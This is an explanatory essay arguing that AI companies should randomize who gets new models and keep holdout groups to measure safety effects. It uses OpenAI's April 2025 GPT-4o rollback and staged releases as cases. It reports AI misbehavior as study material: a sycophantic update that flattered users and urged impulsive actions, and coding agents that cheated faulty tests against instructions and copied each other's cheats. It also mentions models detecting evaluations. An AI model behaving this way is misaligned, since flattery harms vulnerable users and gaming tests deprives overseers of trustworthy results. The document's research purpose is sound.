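# Randomizing AI releases to learn their effects on safety

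## What can no longer be learned once everyone has a new AI system?

In a randomized rollout, chance decides who gets a new product, treatment or policy first. The people still waiting serve as a comparison for those who already have it. Medical researchers, economists who study public policy and internet companies all use random assignment to find out what an intervention does. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could use a randomized rollout to find out how a new model affects safety. They could also use one to test a new safeguard, such as a filter, refusal rule or crisis message meant to reduce harm from a model.

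Nobody yet knows much about how these systems affect their users. About half of American adults use chatbots, and some users have suffered delusions or taken their own lives after long exchanges with one. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by a technology commission of the Virginia legislature, found little scientific evidence that particular design features cause emotional harm across a whole population, and most of the evidence it did find was correlational. The commission attributes this to the newness of the technology and the many other things that affect a person's state of mind. The way companies release their products probably contributes too. When everyone gets a new version in the same week, nobody is left on the old one to compare with, and even when a company releases it to trusted customers first, those customers may differ from everyone else in ways that make the comparison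 misleading.

### Two outcomes, one of them unseen

Let Y be 1 if a particular user comes to some specified harm in a given month, and 0 if she doesn't. Her potential outcomes are Y(1), the value Y would take if she had the new model, and Y(0), the value it would take if she had the old one. The causal effect of the new model on her is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0).

But she gets only one of the two versions. If she gets the new model, the company's records can include her Y(1), but her Y(0) is a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to her on a different version or on none. Better logging can't recover her Y(0), because the events it describes never happened.

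Researchers therefore try to estimate an average, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where E means the average over all users. It equals the rate of harm if everyone had the new model minus the rate if everyone had the old one. Researchers can estimate it without seeing both outcomes for any one person, by comparing two groups that got different versions and are otherwise alike in whatever affects the harm.

Y(0), the outcome without the new system, deserves more care than it usually gets. Tappin's *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* discusses a study in which people talked over a personal conflict with either a flattering chatbot or one that did not flatter. Those who talked to the flattering chatbot became more certain that they were right and less inclined to apologize. Because the study compared two chatbots, it doesn't show whether the flattering one does more damage than a sympathetic spouse, who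 may well flatter more. When a company updates a model, the natural Y(0) is the outcome under the previous version, because that is what users would otherwise have had. An experiment on a release can therefore find no difference between two versions that are both harmful.

### How early access misleads

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company has two kinds of user. Careful users suffer 2 harms per 1,000 people a month on the old model and 3 on the new one. Risky users, who might be people in crisis or people who like to get around the rules, suffer 10 on the old model and 15 on the new one. The new model raises the rate of harm by 50% for both groups. The company gives early access to 20% of its users and picks customers it trusts, so 90% of them are careful, compared with only 40% of the remaining users.

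| Group | Careful | Risky | Version | Harms per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early access, picked by trust | 90% | 10% | New | 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 15 = 4.2 |
| Everyone else | 40% | 60% | Old | 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 10 = 6.8 |
| Early access, picked by chance | 50% | 50% | New | 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 15 = 9 |
| Everyone else | 50% | 50% | Old | 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 |

With access by trust, the new model does early users more harm than the old one would have, yet it looks more than a third safer, with 4.2 harms per 1,000 against 6.8. Had the early users stayed on the old model, they would have suffered 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.8 harms per 1,000, so the new model added 4.2 − 2.8 = 1.4. But even on the old model, they would have suffered 6.8 − 2.8 = 4.0 fewer harms per 1,000 than everyone else. The company sees only the combined difference, 1.4 − 4.0 = −2.6, and cannot separate the two parts. This is confounding,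 a misleading comparison that arises because the groups already differed before the release.

If the company instead chooses the 20% at random, half of each group will be careful on average, because half of all its users are. The comparison is then 9 against 6 per 1,000, and the difference of 3 per 1,000 is exactly E[Y(1) − Y(0)]. The company doesn't need to know who is careful, because random assignment balances unmeasured traits as well as measured ones, apart from chance differences that shrink as the groups grow.

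A company can sometimes correct for the difference afterwards. If it knows which users are careful, it can remove the problem by comparing careful users with careful users (3 against 2) and risky users with risky users (15 against 10). But the traits that matter most here, such as loneliness, an oncoming breakdown or an intention to do harm, are rarely in the account data. *AI as an intervention*, a paper on AI in medicine, allows for such corrections where randomization is impossible, but asks researchers to use them carefully and to test how far an unmeasured trait could have distorted the result.

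The company could also compare its early users with their own past. Harm among them rose from 2.8 to 4.2, so the new model is worse if nothing else changed in the meantime. But the early users are mostly careful people, and the result holds only for a group like that. A forecast of the same 1.4 rise for the general release would be too low, because harm would actually rise by 3.

### Before and after

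Once everyone has the new model, the company can only compare harm after the release with harm before it. In the example, harm would rise from 6 per 1,000 in the month before release to 9 in the month after. That difference would show the model's effect if the two months were otherwise alike, but they rarely are. A news story about chatbots and suicide may prompt more people to report harm, a school term may end, or a rival's release may draw away the heaviest users. If such changes cut all harm by 40% in the second month, the company would record 5.4 instead of 9 and conclude that its new model had made things slightly better, even though the old model would have led to only 3.6 that month.

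Some American courts help decide who stays in jail before trial by using risk scores, which predict whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit a new crime. After New Jersey brought in such a system, the number of people in pretrial detention fell by 67%. But *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) points out that risk scores tend to arrive together with other reforms, including changes in how prosecutors work, so it is hard to say how much of any fall in jail populations the score caused. Businesses that adopt AI have the same difficulty. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that performance can rise along with AI use because the organization was changing anyway, or because more motivated people took up AI.

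Safeguards are also hard to evaluate because companies often add them after a bad month. A bad month is partly bad luck, so the next one is likely to be better whatever anyone does, and a filter that does nothing will seem to have worked. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* lists it among the weaknesses of before-and-after studies of AI in hospitals, where many evaluations still use that design and only a handful have used randomization.

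Once everyone has a new model, taking it away from a random few would measure the effect of losing it, not the effect of getting it. People who have used a system for months have rearranged their work or their lives around it, so losing it is different from never having had it. They may also refuse to give it up. METR (2026), an organization that measures what AI systems can do, had this problem when it tried to repeat an experiment that randomly assigned software developers' tasks to be done with or without AI. By late 2025, a growing share of developers would not take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they were keeping some tasks out of the study for the same reason. METR judged the data unreliable. It had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse, but it thinks the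 main cause was that developers had come to expect more from AI.

The people who never got the new system change as well. *AI RCTs Are Booming* (2026), from the Center for Global Development, a research institute, warns that control groups in trials of AI may be quietly adopting some other AI, so that a trial compares one AI tool with another instead of with life without AI. Tappin adds that when everybody has a chatbot, the friend you would have called may be busy with their own chatbot. In that sense the loss is permanent, because a company can restore an old model, if it still runs one, but can't restore the conditions under which people were using it.

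A company can still learn a good deal before release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes one way to do this. The company takes the openings of real conversations with the current model, has the new model write the next reply, and counts how often that reply is bad in some defined way. This can show whether the new model is likely to misbehave more often than the old one. Because the method generates a single reply, it may miss how user and model adapt to each other over a longer conversation, a limitation noted in the paper. No user receives the reply, so the method also can't measure what a person would do after reading it, which partly determines whether that person is harmed.

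### The proposal

An A/B test is an experiment that randomly assigns users to version A or version B and compares their outcomes. Online retailers run them routinely. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports on a firm that tested seven uses of generative AI this way, six of them by randomly dividing its customers, without other workflow changes that could distort the comparison. A staged release gives access to one group after another, in an order that may or may not be random. Early access for trusted customers, for example, is a staged release that isn't random. In a randomized rollout, chance decides who gets access first. A holdout group is a randomly chosen group that stays on the old version after others have moved to the new one, so the two versions can still be compared.

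The holdout matters because A/B tests are usually short and cover one change at a time. The clearest argument for it comes from social media. *Social Media Harm Abatement* (Lubin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) observes that large platforms make thousands of changes in parallel, and that even when engineers test each one, they find it hard to know the combined effect on users. The paper proposes that courts settling lawsuits against platforms require a "universal holdout", a group that gets no product updates, typically for six or twelve months, except those that would be unethical to withhold. *Better Feeds* (2025), the Knight-Georgetown Institute's guide to the design of social media feeds, asks platforms to run holdout experiments continuously, each lasting at least twelve months. It also asks them to publish the aggregate results and submit to an independent audit.

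Nobody appears to have set out an equivalent for AI companies' releases, though some writers come close. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* calls for regular randomized trials, ideally every six months, of how much AI helps people with biology. METR (2026) published the fuller text, which limits the idea to releases that a company can at least partly reverse. These trials would run alongside a release, however, and would not determine who gets the product. On the internet forum LessWrong, Joey KL argues that, because models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, companies should deploy them gradually as an extra layer of safety assurance. But a company can do that without choosing at random who gets access first.

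So the proposal has to draw on clinical trials, policy evaluation and online experiments. When an AI company plans a reversible change and has no overriding reason to give it to particular people or withhold it from them, it should randomize who gets which version and when. It should set and record the probabilities beforehand, keep a holdout group long enough for the harms in question to appear, and compare the groups on outcomes it named before it began.

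Chance could decide several things:

- **The model version.** Some users get the new model and others keep the old one.
- **A safeguard.** The model stays the same, and chance decides whether, for example, a crisis message appears early in a worrying conversation or only later. The same can be done with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps: *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) inserts checks at random points in an agent's work to estimate when they improve the result, and finds that this varies a great deal with what the agent is doing.
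- **The date of access.** Everyone gets the new version in the end, which makes a delay easier to accept than a refusal. The clean comparison lasts only as long as the delay, so a wait of two weeks will say little about a dependence that takes six months to form.
- **A default setting.** A chatbot's memory of past conversations might start switched on for some users and off for others, all of whom can change it. Comparing the groups as assigned gives the effect of the default. It does not give the effect of memory itself, because some people in each group will have flipped the switch.

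Writing Y(1) for a user assumes that her outcome depends only on her own version, and even a perfect lottery doesn't guarantee this. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, show how the assumption can fail in a trial of pretrial risk scores in Dane County, Wisconsin. A single judge saw the score in even-numbered cases but not in odd-numbered ones. A judge who wants to treat all defendants alike may ignore the score when she has it, or apply its pattern to cases where she doesn't. Either way, the trial won't show what she would do if she saw the score every time. Effects of one person's version on someone else's outcomes are called spillovers, and AI has many of them. If a new model makes fraud easier, the victims may be using the old model or may never have used a chatbot.

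This problem gets worse as the questions get larger. In *There is no randomising a technological revolution*, Hanney fears that the big questions about AI don't call for clean causal estimates. He is probably right about those questions, since there is no second economy to use as a comparison. But a lottery can help answer narrower questions, such as whether one version of a chatbot harms its users more than the previous one.

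A trial's findings will also become outdated. CGD finds that the average registered trial of AI takes 11.3 months from start to finish, long enough for more than three generations of models to be released and replaced. *Just Trial Once* (Chen and Oberst, 2025) offers a partial remedy for models that support human decisions. Under certain assumptions, including some about how far users trust the model, data from an earlier trial can put upper and lower bounds on the effect of a later model that the trial didn't include. The method still requires an initial randomized trial.

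## How do AI companies test and stage releases now?

AI companies already assign some users to new models at random. OpenAI does so in small A/B tests shortly before a release, and Anthropic has done the same with the planning mode of Claude Code, its programming tool. But once a release begins, who gets it first usually depends on whether the company trusts a customer, what the customer pays, and which country the customer lives in. Much larger groups then wait days or weeks for the new version, but because they weren't chosen at random, comparing them with the customers who already have it can't reliably show the version's effects.

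OpenAI, at least, has the tools to change this. In September 2025 it bought Statsig, which makes software for running A/B tests, and put Statsig's founder in charge of the technology behind its applications.

### The checks before a release

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), written after the company had to withdraw an update to ChatGPT, describes in unusual detail how a company decides to release a model. At the time, OpenAI put each candidate model through four kinds of checks.

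In offline evaluations, OpenAI gave the model fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics and coding, and scored the replies for ability, personality and general usefulness. Experienced staff also talked to the model, a step the company informally calls "vibe checks". They relied partly on taste, and looked for problems that the automated tests and A/B tests might miss.

Safety evaluations could block a launch. They mostly covered harm a malicious user might do with the model, but also its answers in high-stakes conversations, such as those about suicide or health. OpenAI checked whether its most capable models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and had people inside and outside the company try to break the safeguards (red teaming). It also measured deception and hallucination (false statements presented as fact), but mainly to track progress.

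If a model looked like an improvement and had been through the safety checks, OpenAI gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test. OpenAI compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two replies shown side by side, and patterns of use. Of the four checks, only the A/B test could show how changing the model affected ordinary users, while the other three examined what the model wrote.

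### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT, and in its first year OpenAI gave it five major updates to personality and helpfulness. The company tested many small training changes separately and then combined them. During one stage of training, reward signals score the model's replies, and the training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent information.

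Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI later concluded that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The resulting model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. The universal holdout that Lubin and colleagues propose for social media would detect combined effects like this one.

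The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the A/B test seemed to show that users liked the new version. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off. No evaluation in the launch process tracked sycophancy, although researchers elsewhere in the company were studying emotional reliance. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' unease. It started the release on Thursday, April 24 and finished it on Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. It has since called the launch the wrong decision.

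The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarizes a *New York Times* investigation, gives a less flattering account. A version known internally as "HH" won the A/B tests because people came back to it more often. The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for the chatbot's tone, warned that HH was too sycophantic, but management approved it to favor engagement. In both accounts, a randomized test outweighed the doubts of experienced staff, but the accounts differ on how clear those doubts were. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, whereas the *Times* reported that the Model Behavior team had done so before launch. If the *Times* is right, OpenAI had been correctly warned about sycophancy and gave more weight to a test that didn't measure it.

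The *Times* also found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. These crises should not be attributed to the April update, which most users had for less than a week. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was already receiving worrying emails in March, and the March version that OpenAI restored also had problems with sycophancy. Even a perfect comparison of the two versions would have measured only how much more harm the April version did.

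### The right method with the wrong outcome

Neither account suggests that the randomization failed. Let S be 1 if a user approves of the model, by the company's chosen measure, and 0 if not. The A/B test estimated E[S(1) − S(0)], the average effect of the update on approval, probably correctly, because people did like the update. But a company worried about safety needs to know E[Y(1) − Y(0)], the average effect on harm. Approval was a stand-in outcome, an easily measured substitute for the outcome that matters.

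With a million users in each group instead of ten thousand, OpenAI could have measured the change in approval to within a fraction of a percentage point, but it would still have learned nothing about harm.

Medicine has a well-known case of the same error. Irregular heartbeats often precede sudden death in people who have survived a heart attack, so in the 1980s doctors gave survivors drugs that suppressed them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then randomly assigned survivors to a drug or a placebo and counted deaths. Two of the drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats, but more than twice as many people died on them as on the placebo. Although irregular heartbeats predicted death among untreated patients, doctors could not judge the drugs by their effect on heartbeat alone, because the drugs affected survival in other ways too.

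Thumbs-up ratings can fail in a similar way. Flattery also raises them, so a model with more thumbs-up isn't necessarily better for people. Collecting ratings is still reasonable because, as OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

Another weakness of the April test was that OpenAI had used user ratings both to help train the update and to help judge it. Training had pushed the model towards replies that earn a thumbs-up, so a good score in the A/B test partly showed that the training had worked, and was poor evidence that the training had the right goal.

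OpenAI could also have used the same random groups to measure sycophancy, by having people or another model grade a sample of replies from each group. After April 25, it could have kept a few percent of users on the previous version as a holdout group, for comparison during the weekend when it was trying to work out what had happened. The flattery was so blatant that the company noticed it without a holdout group, but a milder version of the same change might have stayed in place for months.

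After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behavior, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also planned an "alpha" phase for people who volunteer to try models early. Volunteers can report that a model is behaving strangely, but because they choose to take part, comparing them with other users would introduce the confounding that an A/B test removes.

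The promise to block launches seems to have had some effect. In September 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that the company was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorized behavior. A lottery would be inappropriate here, because a company that already has good reason to think a model is unsafe doesn't need to expose a random group of people to it to find out.

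### What repeated tests select for

One badly chosen outcome can mislead a company once. A habit of shipping whatever wins A/B tests could shape its models over years.

Return visits are easy to count and closely tied to revenue, so a company that runs many tests has strong reasons to watch them. A model can bring people back by being more useful, but also by agreeing with them, ending every answer with another question, encouraging emotional attachment, or giving confident answers it can't support so that users don't try a rival. If the company keeps the updates that increase return visits, it will select for these habits along with the useful ones, even if nobody on the staff wants them. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* describe a harmless use of the same criterion. Since August 2026, ChatGPT's recommendations have favored plugins that people keep using after they install them. Continued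 use is a reasonable sign of a good plugin, but it might be a sign of dependence when someone talks to a chatbot every night.

The pressure from A/B tests has probably been weak so far. A test that decides whether to ship provides at most one bit of information about what users reward, while training uses a vast number of scored replies.

A small model with invented numbers shows how the pressure could build up. Suppose each candidate update changes return visits and flattery by normally distributed amounts with mean zero and a correlation of 0.3, and the company ships the half of its candidates that do best on return visits. The average shipped update then raises return visits by 0.8 standard deviations and flattery by 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 standard deviations. After n shipped updates, selection has raised flattery by 0.24n standard deviations, while chance has moved it up or down by roughly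 √n. After five updates, selection has added 1.2 and chance has moved flattery by about 2.2, so nobody could tell that selection was having an effect. After 100 updates, selection has added 24, more than twice the roughly 10 due to chance.

GPT-4o had received five major updates by the time of the rollback. Claude Code had 92 changes in October 2025 alone, though many of them probably had nothing to do with how the model treats people, and possibly none were decided by A/B tests.

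The April update shows how the same result can happen faster. When a company trains a model on user ratings, the one-bit limit no longer applies, because every rated reply can change the model. The obvious defense is to measure the unwanted behavior too, and to reject any update that makes it worse, even if users like the update.

### Measuring sycophancy in an A/B test

A few months later, OpenAI did measure sycophancy in gpt-5-main, the fast version of the model that replaced GPT-4o. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which OpenAI published with the model to describe its safety tests, reports on sycophancy in two ways.

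The offline evaluation used a fixed set of messages that resembled real use and might draw out a sycophantic reply. The score, where lower is better, fell 64%, from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for gpt-5-main. OpenAI also randomly sampled replies from early A/B tests on live users. Compared with the latest GPT-4o, gpt-5-main gave sycophantic replies 69% less often to free users and 75% less often to paying users.

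This appears to be the clearest published case of an AI company using an A/B test on a new model to measure a safety problem. It is much better than counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The live figures are fairly close to the offline figure, which is some evidence that the fixed messages were a reasonable guide to what people would see, although the two scales differ.

The sycophancy section of the card gives relative falls without the underlying rates, the number of users or a margin of error. A 69% fall could take sycophancy from 10% of replies to 3.1%, or from 1% to 0.31%, and the difference matters when deciding how much effort the problem deserves. OpenAI had also trained GPT-5 with a sycophancy score as a reward. If the same or a similar grader judged the replies in the A/B test, the model may have learned in part to avoid what that grader recognizes. Human graders who played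 no part in the training would be a useful check.

Sampling replies rather than users can also distort the comparison, because users were randomly assigned to a version but decided for themselves how much to write. If the people who most enjoy flattery write less once the new model stops providing it, their conversations become a smaller share of the sample, and the rate of sycophancy falls even if the model treats each remaining person exactly as before. Computing a rate for each user and then averaging over everyone assigned to the version would reduce this problem but not eliminate it, since a user who leaves has no replies to grade.

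Later OpenAI documents cover more serious matters and still focus on replies. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes an October 3 update, made with the help of more than 170 mental health experts, that cut replies falling short of the desired behavior in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. In the card for GPT-5.1, OpenAI added what it calls early online measurements of mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. It wants these alongside offline tests because live measurements show how common a risk is and how users' behavior shifts, while the offline conversations are closer to a worst case and often very long. In the card for GPT-5.2, OpenAI reports better offline scores on suicide, mental health and emotional reliance, but cautions that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic.

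Live measurement is an improvement, but unless users were assigned the new model at random, something other than the model could explain a difference in the number of worrying replies. Worrying replies are also only a proxy for what happens to users, though a much better one than a thumbs-up. To learn whether a change kept people out of crisis, the company would have to follow everyone in each group, including those who stopped chatting. OpenAI noted in the GPT-5 system card that emotional dependency and distress are hard to measure partly because they seem to be rare, and small A/B tests are poorly suited to measuring rare events.

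### Who gets a release first

A full release reaches far more people than an A/B test does, and it often takes days or weeks. A company could randomize the order in which people get access, but how much it could learn from this depends on why it is making them wait.

In its first famous staged release, OpenAI published the text generator GPT-2 in order of model size over the course of 2019. It announced GPT-2 in February but published only the smallest version because it feared misuse. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay gave researchers time to look for problems. But everyone could get each version on the same day, so researchers could only compare the months after a release with the months before. A lottery for access would have been hard to arrange because OpenAI was publishing the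 model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who downloaded them could share copies, so OpenAI could not have limited them to a random half of the public or taken them back.

ChatGPT runs on computers that OpenAI controls, so the company can give different versions to different people and later change who gets which one. According to its release notes, GPT-6 Astra went first to "a limited set of organizations" on September 3, 2026, with wider access planned within days. An optional feature called Computer History, which records what a person does in apps and on websites, became available to some paying customers on August 13. A week later it reached the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland, but only on the Pro plan. Access also depends on what people pay. Under the September limits for voice conversations, subscribers on the $200 Pro plan could talk to the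 GPT-Live-1 model without limit, Plus subscribers could use it for three hours a day, and those on the cheaper Go plan got three hours with a smaller model. Anyone who compared these groups to find out whether long voice conversations make people lonely would be comparing people with different incomes and different reasons for using ChatGPT.

OpenAI missed a modest opportunity with the Astra release, which included a monitor that can pause a conversation when the model may have misread its instructions. OpenAI could have chosen at random which eligible organizations got access first, and run the same monitor on the older model for those still waiting. It could then have compared how often each model went wrong. Even a few days is long enough to count mistakes that happen many times an hour.

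*The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Trump administration had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a short list of trusted partners, because of how the model might be misused. Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period". As in the earlier example of access by trust, a good record among these customers is weak evidence of what would happen with everybody else. But starting with trusted customers was the safeguard, and choosing them by lottery instead would defeat its purpose, since a random draw would sometimes pick an attacker.

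A lottery could have decided which approved customers got access first. Comparing early and later customers would have shown how access affected companies of that kind, such as whether they found and fixed more flaws in their software. It would not have shown how much damage attackers could do, since most of that harm would fall on people outside the comparison.

When a new model is only slightly more capable than the old one, a few weeks of restricted access seem to do little to stop attackers, because the restriction prevents only harm they couldn't already cause with the previous model or a competitor's. Staging may matter more for how a model treats its own users. OpenAI expected the April 2025 update to be fairly subtle and didn't announce it, but the model's manner caused trouble without any great leap in ability. People who wait in a randomized rollout also give up little when the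 improvement is small, although detecting a small effect takes a larger group.

OpenAI deliberately changed the model's manner in ChatGPT for Teens, released in August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company automatically moves people into this version if they say they are 13 to 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18. The chatbot should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens*, adds that reminders to take a break come more often than before, and that the company expected to finish the worldwide release within two weeks, except in Australia. Full availability there was expected on September 8, three weeks after the start, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026).

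Assigning people to ChatGPT's teen version by age can't substitute for random assignment. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT for Teens* explains that a new age prediction can move an adult's account into the teen version and that the adult can leave by proving their age, so the adults who stay are those who don't mind or haven't noticed.

The Australian delay offers a slightly better comparison. A researcher could take the change in some outcome among teenagers elsewhere and subtract the change among Australian teenagers over the same three weeks. This removes any fixed difference between the countries, but it fails if something else changed in only one place during those weeks. Across much of the Northern Hemisphere, teenagers go back to school in late August and early September, while Australian pupils are in the middle of the school year. A shift in homework, sleep or mood could therefore come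 from the new term instead of the new chatbot.

If OpenAI had randomized the order in which accounts got the changes within each country, the school calendar would have affected early and late accounts alike. The comparison would still have lasted only two weeks and measured only the combined effect of all the changes. A better plan might have given every teenager the protections against self-harm content on the first day, then randomly varied a milder feature, such as the frequency of break reminders, over a full school term.

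SmarterArticles' *The Experiment Already Running* (2026) points out that on September 8, the day Australia was due to get full access, OpenAI opened applications for $5 million in grants to study how AI affects people aged 13 to 17. It planned to notify applicants by mid-November. By then, no teenagers would be intentionally kept on the old version for grant holders to study. The grant holders could still run trials of new features if they were allowed to assign them, but it would be too late to measure the effect of the launch itself.

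OpenAI's latest public account of its releases, *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026), emphasizes review and monitoring. It covers research, use inside the company, and release to customers. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes the steps. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next. Employees use the model in their own work first, and OpenAI reviews the monitoring alerts from that period before the public release. It runs further evaluations and brings in outside testers for its most capable models. After release, AI agents and human reviewers search across accounts for people misusing the model for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for misbehavior by the model itself.

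None of these steps compares randomly assigned groups of users. Employees are especially unrepresentative, since they know the product well and few of them are trying to abuse it. The search for misuse could support an experiment, however. If OpenAI were unsure whether an additional filter helped, it could switch the filter on for a random half of accounts, keep all existing protections on for every account, and have reviewers count the confirmed cases of misuse without knowing which half each account was in. The reviewers would have to search both halves equally hard, or a filter that raises many alarms would seem to cause the misuse it uncovers.

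OpenAI also has two programs that give stronger capabilities only to people it has vetted, Daybreak for defenders against cyberattacks and Rosalind for life scientists. OpenAI shouldn't decide whom to trust at random. But if more applicants pass the vetting than it can admit in a given month, it could admit them in random order. Comparing those admitted earlier with those still waiting would show what earlier access enabled people to do.

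## Which experimental design fits which release decision?

A company can randomize a release by user, by whole firm or school, or by date. When it can't withhold a product from anyone, it can randomize invitations to use it. The choice depends mainly on whether the harm would fall on the person who has the new version, on the people around them, or on strangers.

### Assigning individual users

The simplest design is an ordinary A/B test, which randomly assigns each user to a version. It suits changes that affect only the people who get them, such as the timing of a crisis message. Showing that message to one user rarely affects another.

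The notation Y(1) and Y(0) leaves out spillovers. With n users, user i's outcome could depend on all n assignments, so the full notation is Yᵢ(z₁, …, zₙ), where each z is 1 for the new version and 0 for the old one. The effect of a general release is the average of Yᵢ(1, …, 1) − Yᵢ(0, …, 0) over all users. A user-level experiment never puts everyone on the same version, so it estimates this effect only if there are no spillovers.

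Even then, the company has to choose carefully which outcome to measure, because a new model changes what people ask of it. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an example of two models that help people write emails. Both write a usable routine email 90% of the time, but the better model's emails are usually excellent, and people who get an excellent email come back with a harder request, such as a message raising a concern about their team's direction. The better model succeeds at 70% of hard requests and the weaker one at 30%. On the second request, users of the better model mostly ask for something hard, and it succeeds 72% of the time. Users of the weaker model mostly stick to routine emails, and it succeeds 83% of the time. An A/B test that counted successes would favor the weaker model, although the better one does at least as well on both kinds of request.

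Safety metrics can mislead in the same way. People in crisis may confide more often in a chatbot that responds to them well, which would increase the share of its conversations that look worrying. Counting hospital admissions among everyone assigned to each version would avoid this.

### When one person's version affects someone else

Spillovers can hide a harm completely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company gives half its users a model that makes fraud easier, and the number of fraud victims rises from 10 to 14 per 1,000 people. Fraudsters target people regardless of which version those people use, so the rate rises to 14 in both groups and the experiment finds no effect. Malware victims are also spread across both groups, and one user's persuasive falsehood may reach thousands of readers. The company could count fraud attempts per account instead of victims, but a fraudster who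 gets the more cautious version can open another account and try again.

Colleagues share what they make with AI, so some benefits may appear only when a whole team has it. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) studied 7,137 workers at 66 firms, half of whom were randomly assigned access to Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Those with access spent less time on email but no less time in meetings. Each firm could buy only 300 licenses, so the median worker had only one close coworker with Copilot. The experiment couldn't show whether meetings would change if everyone in them had it. Results differed little between workers who had more close coworkers with Copilot and those who had fewer, which suggests that spillovers were small while few people had it.

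AI agents can influence one another much more strongly. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. The agent could honestly fail the test or report it, or it could cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected, which the instructions forbade. In one experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and let every agent see the code that six neighbors had submitted in the previous round. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

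Some of that gap may come from other things neighboring agents share, such as a problem that invites cheating, rather than from copying. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, despite the planted cheaters. Vaid's controlled comparisons are stronger evidence. Adding only one teammate's cheat to a shared record, marked as accepted, raised cheating from 44% to 96% for one OpenAI model and from 9% to 86% for another. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so the size of the spillover depends heavily on the model.

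A company that tests a new model on half of the agents in a shared codebase can underestimate the model's effect, because agents can copy one another. Suppose the old model cheats on 5% of tasks when it works alone, and the new one on 30%. If the old model's agents copy the new model's cheats and reach 25%, the company will see a difference of 5 percentage points, even though switching every agent to the new model would raise the cheating rate by 25 points. In a test on ordinary users, the two groups can also affect each other if the company trains the model on conversations from both.

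### Assigning whole groups

If spillovers stay within firms, schools or regions, a company can randomize those groups instead. Everyone in the chosen groups gets the new version, and everyone else keeps the old one. Assuming little spills over between groups, the comparison estimates the effect of giving a version to a whole group, including the effects members have on each other. Wilder and Zhou (2025), in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact*, recommend this design when a system operates at the level of a hospital or school and can't be limited cleanly to certain individuals. The design suits the release of a new coding agent to business customers, since a firm's agents share code with each other far more than with agents elsewhere.

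Vaid used the same approach to test a safeguard. In some networks, honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, and in others they stayed silent. On the problem where cheating spread, after three rounds 12% of agents were cheating in the networks with warnings and 30% in the networks without them. If Vaid had instead varied the warnings from agent to agent within one network, the agents without their own warning would have benefited from the others' warnings.

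A company can construct groups where no natural ones exist. *Graph cluster randomization* (2013) describes how to divide a network of connected users into clusters and randomize the clusters. *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing* (2026) uses this approach at Kuaishou, a video platform, and reports much less spillover than with user-level assignment. Chatbots usually have no friend lists, but a company could group accounts that share a workspace or a family plan.

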